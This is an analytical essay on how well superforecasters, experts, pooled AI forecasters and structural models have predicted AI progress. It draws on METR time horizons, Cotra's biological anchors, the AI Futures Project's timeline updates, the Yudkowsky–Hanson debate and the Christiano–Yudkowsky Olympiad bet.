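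On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median superforecaster thought an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert thought 2030. The median superforecaster expected most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists in 2047, and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The definitions and participants differ, so the reversal is only suggestive.

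The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so almost all of the growth the panel had expected by December had already happened.

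METR's November report makes the medians look much too low, though its figures are for 50% success on newer tasks and don't directly measure what the panel was asked to forecast. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at the same rate, about every 3.6 months from May, it would pass eight hours in about October 2026 and reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times both medians for the year. The superforecasters' date for the eight-hour mark would then be about two years late and the experts' about four. Naam's extrapolation of METR's chart is higher still.

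In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The top quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

As a yes-or-no forecast, 60% was on the right side, but its timing looks worse. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, it gives about 4% a year, or 5% to 6% for a solution by November 2026. An expert who thought the breakthrough more likely in the 2030s would have implied even less. The FrontierMath forecast was similarly slow. Only 23% of the experts expected the benchmark to be saturated by the end of 2030, and Epoch declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026. Both figures come from experts, so they show that specialists were slow to expect these advances, but not whether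 generalists were slower.

One of the panel's questions is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it first seemed. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would later choose each scenario as the best match. The institute first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of panellists will pick a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure. The institute later changed its wording.

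The same critic complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could handle half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. One of the report's writers replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that other questions covered a wider range. That reply is fair but limited, and the benchmark questions, which have numerical answers, are much better evidence of who forecasts well.

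### Superforecasters are a poor stand-in for foxes

We would learn little about foxes and hedgehogs even if one group were clearly more accurate, because the projects' organisers sorted people by track record or profession, and neither shows how many frameworks a person uses. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts superforecasters at about 1.5% of a group of volunteer forecasters, and they could include a hedgehog whose one big idea happened to suit the questions. An AI specialist may combine engineering, economics and history, as a fox would.

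Their record may not carry over to AI either. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that skill in one domain may not transfer to another. Hadshar also notes limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI. The four outcomes from 2022 are consistent with this. If superforecasters were less accurate about AI because most of them were new to it, the comparison measured their knowledge of the subject, and a fox who had read as little about it would have had the same trouble.

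None of these projects reports forecasters' reasoning styles alongside their accuracy on AI questions, and such a study may not exist yet. So there is no direct evidence on whether foxes forecast AI better or worse than hedgehogs.

The material for a study exists. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote millions of words of explanation, and the panel's first three rounds added 1.7 million. A researcher could score these explanations with a language model, as Karvetski and colleagues did, then compare fox-like and hedgehog-like forecasters within each group, AI experts and superforecasters. This would partly separate style from knowledge.

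The main obstacle would be having too few results. Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. With four linked AI outcomes, all on the fast side, the study might do little more than identify who had been optimistic about AI. The panel could supply better evidence because it adds questions every month, and some of them concern things, such as hiring and investment, that need not move with benchmark scores.

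## Does averaging several models or forecasters improve forecasts about AI?

Averaging usually gives a better forecast than picking one forecaster at random. But it has done little to correct the most common mistake about AI, which is expecting too little progress. Most forecasters made that mistake, so their average was too low as well.

### Why averaging works, and when it fails

Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2040. If two people had forecast 2030 and 2050, each would have been ten years out, but their average would have been exactly right. If they had forecast 2050 and 2060, their average of 2055 would have been 15 years out, the same as the average of their individual errors of 10 and 20 years.

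When errors are squared, as in the Brier score, the gain from averaging can be calculated exactly. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts, which measures how far they spread around their average. In the first example that is 100 − 100 = 0, and in the second it is 250 − 25 = 225, or 15². So the average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, though it can easily score worse than the best of them.

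Averaging more forecasters helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If N forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ between any two of them, the average's typical error is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) times an individual's. Averaging 100 forecasters therefore cuts the error to a tenth of an individual's if the correlation is zero, but only to 71% if it is 0.5, and adding thousands more would barely reduce it further.

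According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of all participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. If accuracy followed a bell curve, that would put the median ahead of about 84% of participants. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

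Averaging helped much less on AI. For the four AI outcomes in the last section, the mean of the superforecasters' and experts' probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.695, while the two groups' own scores average 0.701. Both groups had given each outcome a probability below 50%, so there were almost no opposing errors to cancel. The experts alone did better than the combined forecast, scoring 0.58.

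### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

One person can also combine several views. In 2014, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and limits the weight of any perspective that is very uncertain, however extreme its claim.

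Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might help people to colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then cuts the space charity's figure by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer vaccination and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. Those cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate, which can still exceed the vaccine charity's figure if the original was big enough. A cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one shaky point in the space charity's favour, and chooses the vaccine charity because it has a stronger organisation, a better record and the experts' support.

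The limit on weight makes cluster thinking different from plain averaging, in which one enormous number can outweigh all the others. Karnofsky argues that it leads to better decisions. A long chain of steps can go badly wrong if one step is missing or much less likely than it seemed. Successful prediction systems in finance and politics generally combine several models. When an action's main effects will be ones nobody thought of, expert opinion and past records may be a better guide than a list of foreseen outcomes.

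He claimed only that his approach improves decisions, not that it makes beliefs more accurate. Someone can choose the vaccine charity without deciding how likely space colonisation is. His argument therefore supports a fox's habits in choosing what to do about AI more than it supports any particular way of calculating p(doom).

Karnofsky nevertheless thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. Other people can see which assumption to attack in a chain of steps, and the chain can lead to a conclusion that conventional wisdom would have ruled out at the start. He also believes sequence thinking is often necessary for understanding a subject deeply enough to make good predictions in unfamiliar conditions. In his experience, people who rely on it ask naive questions at first but eventually understand more, while cluster thinkers have sensible opinions early on and improve less with study.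 He had resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including some about global catastrophes, because they looked like naive chains of logic, but he later found that their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than he had assumed. His solution is to use sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

Karnofsky notes that his distinction between sequence and cluster thinking overlaps with the one between hedgehogs and foxes, but the two aren't the same. Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI, for example, is sequence thinking, though he held its premises with the doubt typical of a fox.

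### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

Anyone who averages probabilities also has to choose how to average them. Suppose a group worried about AI gives a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a sceptical group gives 0.12%.

The simple mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives a much lower figure. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is about 58, and odds of 1 to 58 are a probability of 1.7%.

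| Two forecasts | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 20% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 0.00002% and 77% | 38.5% | 0.08% |

The last row uses the lowest and highest estimates from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The rule for combining forecasts hardly matters when forecasters roughly agree, but it can matter more than anything else in the calculation when one estimate is hundreds of times higher than the other.

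The simple mean makes sense when the groups hold rival accounts of the world, only one of which is right, and nobody can tell which. If each account has a 50% chance of being right, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 10%. The sceptics' exact number then hardly matters, since cutting it from 0.12% to zero would lower the mean only from 10.06% to 10%. The weights matter much more, because a reader who gives the worried group a 20% chance of being right gets an overall chance of about 4%.

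The geometric mean of odds suits cases where both groups are judging the same evidence and are as likely to overstate the odds by a given factor as to understate them by that factor. Here it implies that each group's odds are off by a factor of about 14. Low forecasts have a lot of influence. If the sceptics had said 0.0012%, a hundredth of their actual figure, the result would fall from 1.7% to about 0.17%. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the result zero, no matter how many people disagreed.

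Most of the dispute over AI catastrophe is about the behaviour of capable AIs. This is closer to a conflict between rival accounts than to two readings of one measurement, so it favours the simple mean, with weights the reader has thought about. The median, which the tournament used, has a different weakness, because in a group split between two camps it depends mostly on which camp has more members.

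### Do pooled AI forecasters do better?

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they are cheap enough to run in large numbers that pooling is easy to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often need judgment about one-off events.

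The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026. Four months before that date, in July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first AI to do so. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

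In Cassi's system, several models answer each question, and another model examines their reasoning and settles on a final number. But the system also breaks the question into parts and searches for recent information, so its rank doesn't show how much of the gain comes from pooling. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a simpler test from 2024, in which Schoenegger and colleagues pooled forecasts from 12 language models and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of a human crowd. With only 31 questions, though, the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

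The forecasting site Metaculus has clearer evidence on which forecasters to include in a pool. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The ten best bots, pooled, finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap well within chance. All 274 bots, pooled, finished 12.08 points behind. Individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, so the best bots did better against them as a team than alone. Pooling probably helped the good bots, but the 264 weaker ones added more error than they cancelled.

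ForecastBench's human score is an average. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model, and that a fair test would compare one model with one person or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. An AI that matches the superforecasters' median may therefore be better than most individual superforecasters.

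Critics more seriously doubt that the AI forecasts are independent. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, pointed out in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. On market questions, 442 did worse than the price they started with, and none beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A market price already combines the opinions of many traders, and averaging ten AI systems that copy it only reproduces that price.

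Pooling human and AI forecasters is unlikely to improve forecasts about AI much. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts doubt that this is a real problem. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and by November it had solved one.

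The same assumption can affect forecasts about other subjects. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasting services how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. One service explained that success would be very hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If all three forecasts assumed ordinary progress in AI, their agreement is no evidence that the assumption is right.

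### An averaged timeline model

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 was the most influential attempt to forecast human-level AI by averaging. It estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, and when a developer could afford it. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra made several guesses and weighted them by plausibility. Some were based on how much computation a human brain does. Another, about 10⁴⁵ operations, was an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. The combined forecast's median date was around 2050.

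Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that averaging the guesses in Bio Anchors worked about as well as anyone could hope. The highest and lowest guesses cancelled out, and using only the most plausible guess barely changes the forecast date. The post acknowledges that this may have been luck.

The error was in the growth rate, which every guess shared. Cotra assumed that effective computation, meaning raw computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. If human-level AI needs about a trillion times as much computation as the largest training run in 2020, which used about 10²³ operations, getting there takes about 22 years at the assumed rate and about 12 at the actual one. A tenfold mistake in the guess of how much computation is needed would shift the date by less than two years.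 Cotra had therefore averaged several guesses of the computation needed, which affected the date relatively little, but used a single estimate of the growth rate, which affected it a lot.

Most of the shortfall was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, and had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised the model for depending on one or two rough parameters and gave the algorithm estimate as an example. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, objected that using fixed values for such quantities made the result overconfident. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he expected a new kind of AI to make it irrelevant. That new kind of AI has not appeared, but he was right that 2050 was too late. Cotra moved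 her own median to 2040 in 2022, and Sarma and colleagues report that the same kind of model gives about 2030 with updated data.

In Karnofsky's terms, the report used cluster thinking for one step of a sequence-thinking argument. Averaging made that step less vulnerable to error but did not protect the other steps.

### A structural timeline model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, models AI development in more detail, including how AI speeds up the research that improves it. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, applies roughly the same test to the best human researchers.

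| Date of update | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is late 2029 | First version of the model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | METR's time horizons grew faster than expected, and an impressive new model suggested that coding needs shorter horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and company revenue |
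| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to a judgment about a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the length of task that an Automated Coder must handle, at 80% success, from three years to one.

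The August version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), illustrates the structural model with a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean working 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as staff surveys at Anthropic suggest, the date is November 2027.

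Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when he noticed that this method gave almost the same date as the methods based on time horizons and revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had chosen the inputs for all three. Each method estimates only how much effective computation an Automated Coder needs, and all three use the same forecast of how fast computation grows. A shared forecast also let Cotra's average fail. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

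They also allowed for mistakes in the model. Lifland lengthened his forecast to account for problems he couldn't foresee, and Halstead reduced the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. This is cluster thinking applied to a structural model, and it is usually sensible. If the November forecast is right, though, both adjustments were in the wrong direction.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made that November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), in response to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR's range for the speed-up was wide, so much of the forecast depends on one uncertain measurement. Erdil's objection to Kokotajlo's confidence in the feedback loop also applies here.

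None of these milestones has arrived, so nobody can score the model yet, but the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has a partial record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed the scenario described, and later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, and the model that followed it seems to have been too slow. The group has been unusually open about both errors, and because each forecast has explicit inputs, critics can see which input to check.

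Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to understand the models behind AI forecasts instead of treating the forecasts as data points to average. Some forecasts look comparable but are answers to different questions. In one survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Averaging the two dates gives about 2081, which is not a forecast for either event.

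Averaging Cotra's original date with the AI Futures Project's latest one gives about 2038. Correcting the growth rate in Cotra's model moves its date to about 2030 and removes most of the disagreement, although the two models still forecast slightly different things.

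## Does a new technology reward a deep causal model over an eclectic approach?

A deep causal model can forecast a new technology better than an eclectic approach, but only if someone can tell which model is right before the results come in, and nobody has found a reliable way to do that. For example, correcting the growth rate in Cotra's timeline model improved the forecast more than averaging its guesses did, but at the time its critics disagreed about what needed correcting.

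Tetlock's foxes earned their reputation for accuracy on political and economic questions, most of which resembled earlier ones. Human-level AI has no precedent. Someone with a detailed theory of it can object that a fox can only combine bad comparisons, and that only a model of the mechanism could predict a sudden break.

### The argument for a causal model

Yudkowsky made this objection in a series of 2008 blog posts. He accepted the outside view in some cases, arguing in *The Weak Inside View* and *The Outside View's Domain* that the best method depends on how well people understand what produces the outcome.

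| Kind of problem | Example | Method Yudkowsky recommends |
|---|---|---|
| People understand every part precisely | The path of the first Moon rocket | Calculate the result from the parts |
| People have done the same sort of task many times, and tend to be too optimistic about it | Christmas shopping, writing a textbook | Take the outside view |
| The causes themselves have changed | An AI that improves itself | Reason about the causes, and draw only loose conclusions where the evidence is lopsided |

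An outside view works for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like the next. A commenter on another of the posts, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, called this property exchangeability, meaning that the new case could swap places with any of the old ones without changing what anyone should expect. The commenter doubted that rare, complicated events are exchangeable, but saw no justification for an inside view of them either.

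If past cases aren't exchangeable, the answer depends on which ones a forecaster picks. If AI belongs with electricity and the internet, the base rate of a technology wiping out its makers is zero. If it belongs with new species that outthink the existing ones, the record is much worse, since humans have driven many animals extinct. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote about this problem, Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. He accuses anyone who points out a difference of making excuses, like a manager whose software project is late. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which doesn't relight after it burns out. Yudkowsky argued that people can't settle a dispute over rival reference classes, but can at least look for evidence if they disagree about the mechanism.

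He made a similar point about trends. Moore's law describes the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which human engineers produced while all thinking at about the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over their work, Yudkowsky would expect progress to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted, though he wouldn't say by how much. He accepted extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, because the engineers would still be human.

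The argument is right that a trend can break when its causes change, and that data from before the change may give no warning. But it doesn't follow that people with causal models can predict the breaks. Yudkowsky's main historical example is the first molecule that copied itself, which no trend in a lifeless universe could have revealed. He doubted that he would have foreseen its consequences, and wondered whether he would have expected it to reach the edge of its tidal pool and stop. He also asked how causal arguments had done when they conflicted with trends, and couldn't think of a case.

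One of his own posts makes this kind of mistake. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* he criticised people who expected a neural network to be intelligent because it resembled a brain. He wrote that a computer chip adds because its maker can prove that the transistors will add, not because it resembles an abacus. He thought their expectation was as foolish as building a computer shaped like a little person and hoping it would walk. He added that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how the program would produce intelligence.

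Every leading AI system of 2026 is built on neural networks, and the makers of these systems still can't explain in detail how they work. Yudkowsky's 2025 book even relies on that lack of understanding in its argument. In his defence, he was attacking a bad reason for a belief, and the belief could still be true. He could also say that companies grow these systems rather than design them. But a reader who applied his test in 2008 would have dismissed the approach that worked.

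### Hanson's replies

The economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky, had published the sort of forecast that Yudkowsky was attacking. Hanson had listed four occasions when growth suddenly sped up: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He suggested that another was perhaps overdue, and that the economy would then double in between a week and a month.

Four cases make a very small reference class. One commenter compared the method to predicting the shoe size of the next Miss World from the last four winners. But Hanson didn't rely on the pattern heavily. He gave it a chance of between a quarter and a half of failing, so a failure would surprise him by only one or two bits. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads, and two bits is that of two heads in a row.

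Hanson disputed the contrast between surface and depth in a reply called *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He argued that every prediction ignores some details, and that which details to keep depends on the question. A hammer's length and the mass of its head matter for calculating how hard it hits, but its colour and texture, which are "surface" features for every other purpose, matter for judging it as a wall decoration. He thought the economics of growth supplied the right details for AI, and that researchers had tested its concepts for decades. Yudkowsky had mostly devised his own concepts, such as "optimization", and few other people had used them.

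Yudkowsky answered that the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of details. Calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" nearly assumes that conclusion, and grouping them already relies on an idea of what causes growth.

Hanson's remedy was to test concepts on familiar cases before using them on strange ones. According to MinibearRex's 2012 summary of his post *Test Near, Apply Far*, people should avoid inventing concepts that apply only to distant things. Hanson later wrote, in *Vet Abstractions*, that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they rely on untested concepts. This is good advice, but it doesn't favour his own forecast as much as he implied, because economists tested their growth theories on economies run by people, and the dispute was about what happens when people no longer do the thinking.

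A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* worried that readers who copied Yudkowsky's use of the inside view might fail even if it worked for him. The commenter allowed that Yudkowsky might be able to overcome the usual biases, but argued that most inside views turn out no better than outside ones.

### What people mean by an outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, pointed out that the two sides often use the same words for different things. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he recalled resolving to use the outside view much more after reading Tetlock's work. He later noticed that people used the term for almost any cautious-sounding method. His list includes extending a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction, and "foxy aggregation", which means averaging the answers from several methods with intuitive weights. Cotra's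 timeline model appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

The term "outside view" originally meant a forecast based on a reference class, and Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved one. He worried that people trust the other methods too much because reference classes have a good record. He approved of every method on his lists in some situations, but wanted people to name the one they were using.

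A reviewer of the post thought that tabooing the term went too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody wants to drop those. Another reader kept using both terms, one for reasoning from patterns and the other for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either was better. That use is sensible. Kokotajlo told the reviewer that a more moderate version of his advice would be very sensible too.

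His warning matters for foxes in particular. Suppose someone finds a theory of AI convincing but gives it only half the weight "to stay foxy" and bases the other half on a feeling that drastic change is unlikely. That person is combining one model with a hunch, not with a base rate or other models, and Tetlock's tournaments offer no support for the hunch.

The debate over whether to forecast from causal mechanisms or reference classes also leaves out the method that has best predicted AI's abilities so far, which is extending AI's own trends. Forecasters can extend a trend in benchmark scores without a reference class of earlier human-level AIs, and they need a causal model only to predict when the trend will stop. Many people who thought they had such a model expected it to stop too early.

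### When a confident theorist beats an eclectic

Suppose an event has a true chance q of happening, and a forecaster gives it a probability p. The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the forecast. So the theorist's forecast has a better expected score than an eclectic forecaster's if it is closer to q, and the two tie if q is halfway between them.

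The table gives expected scores, and lower is better. If a theorist says 90% and an eclectic says 10%, the theorist does better only when the true chance is above 50%. If the eclectic says 50%, that threshold rises to 70%.

| True chance of the event | Theorist says 90% | Eclectic says 10% | Someone averages them and says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
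| 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Averaging the theorist's and the eclectic's forecasts gives the best score when the true chance is between 30% and 70%, and it never gives the worst. But if either of them is right, averaging loses most of what that person knew.

The objection is therefore correct whenever the theory is good, but people dispute whether an outsider can recognise a good theory in advance. Suppose one in five confident theories about new technologies is good, and that events predicted at 90% happen 90% of the time when the theory is good and 10% of the time when it is bad. A reader who can't tell the theories apart should give such an event a 26% chance, and will do better by trusting the eclectic. If the reader has a test that 80% of good theories and only 20% of bad ones pass, half of the theories that pass will be good.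 The event's expected chance then rises to 50%, so even after a fairly discriminating test, the theorist's prediction is as likely to be wrong as right.

There are few candidates for such a test. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* uses the example of Einstein, who found the right equations after checking very few numbers, and so must have ruled out most of the alternatives by good reasoning. That inference is fair, but only because we now know he was right. A commenter complained that Yudkowsky's case for his own depth amounted to "Trust me", because he says that critics haven't done the necessary homework and that he can't tell them what it is. Hanson's test of whether a concept works on familiar cases is more useful, and so is a record of earlier forecasts, if the theorist has one.

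### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has been making forecasts from his own theories for more than 25 years, so his record is an obvious test of the objection. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, collected Yudkowsky's misses in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

| Yudkowsky's view | When | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and lead to extinction by default | 1999 | Wrong |
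| His own small team will build an AI that surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| A small team with little computing power will find a few insights and build an AI that rewrites itself and takes over | 2008 | Looks wrong, since progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |
| The arguments for AI risk justify a chance of doom of about 50% | Early 2010s | Disputed. Garfinkel thinks they relied too much on a sudden takeoff |
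| Theorems about consistent choice show that advanced AIs will pursue goals | Mid-2010s | Disputed. Garfinkel thinks they show little about real AIs |

Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He had only skimmed some of the older writing and thought there was about a 50% chance he would have to correct something. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology and has since disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel counted the nanotechnology forecast anyway because both it and the current forecast are confident predictions that a new technology will soon kill everyone. He concluded that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probabilities no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

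The 2008 debate is a better test than the forecasts Yudkowsky made at 20, because Hanson was answering the same question. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. No such thing has happened. If it had, the evidence would have favoured Yudkowsky by more than three bits. If it never does, the evidence will favour Hanson by only 0.99 to 0.90, or about 0.14 bits, which is too little to discredit Yudkowsky's forecast or to show much about which man forecasts better.

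Their pictures of the future differ more than those numbers do. Yudkowsky's median scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a programming team without the world noticing. He said economic output might plausibly rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated content would matter more, which Garfinkel judges closer to what happened. But Hanson also accepted the view of older AI researchers that success by programming was many decades away, and guessed that computer emulations of human brains would arrive first. No emulation is in sight, AI already does a growing share of AI research, and neither man foresaw deep learning.

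Yudkowsky thinks he came out of the debate better. He says that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that mastered Go, were surprising on Hanson's kind of gradual view, and that he himself was right early on about how important AI would be. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic gives him some more recent support, because it is evidence for the feedback loop at the centre of his theory. However, the loop has started in a large company after years of visible progress, rather than in a basement.

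Other researchers have objected to Garfinkel's whole approach. One replied that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that a mixed record is unavoidable for anyone who attempts it. Someone who makes no bold claims never gets one wrong, and someone who quietly adopts the average opinion of their colleagues will look well calibrated while contributing no ideas. If readers trusted only such people, they would be relying on people who defer to one another.

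This reply is right about ideas but much weaker about probabilities. Yudkowsky helped establish AI risk as a subject, and most of his critics argue in terms he supplied. Garfinkel granted that and asked only whether to believe a forecast near 100%. A record of original, confident and often mistaken theories is a good reason to listen to the next one, but not to accept its probability. Gardner and Tetlock similarly said that some hedgehog has usually predicted each great surprise.

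Yudkowsky's own rules also count against the number. In 2008 he wrote that someone reasoning about a new process from the inside can dare only "a tentative conclusion", and only when the evidence is extremely lopsided. To meet that standard he has to believe that the evidence for catastrophe is that lopsided, and Carlsmith and many other people who know the evidence well don't think it is.

### The Olympiad bet

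Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano found one question on which their views of AI progress led to different short-run forecasts. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano, who expected smooth progress, put the probability at no more than 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. Christiano published the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

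In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. The official challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, but Yudkowsky had specified that the ability need only exist by the end of 2025. According to a later comment, Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by a factor of two, or one bit. Without a gold medal, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or about an eighth of a bit. A reader who had trusted the two men equally, and considered nobody else, should now give Yudkowsky about 67% and Christiano 33%. Four such wins in a row would raise Yudkowsky's share to 94%.

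Even the one bit probably gives Yudkowsky's theory too much credit. Christiano noted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question carefully, and said it would be reasonable not to move much. He didn't think the result would reveal much about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is generally smooth, because there was hardly any trend in AI mathematics to extend. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Another said 30%, and explained this by an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, that intuition scored almost one bit more than Yudkowsky's theory.

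Both men had also expected no gold medal. Yudkowsky's 16% has a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% has 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. Christiano's figure was almost the same as the median of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would change his forecasts as well as his opinion of Yudkowsky. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Stating this beforehand is a good fox habit, since it makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result meant nothing.

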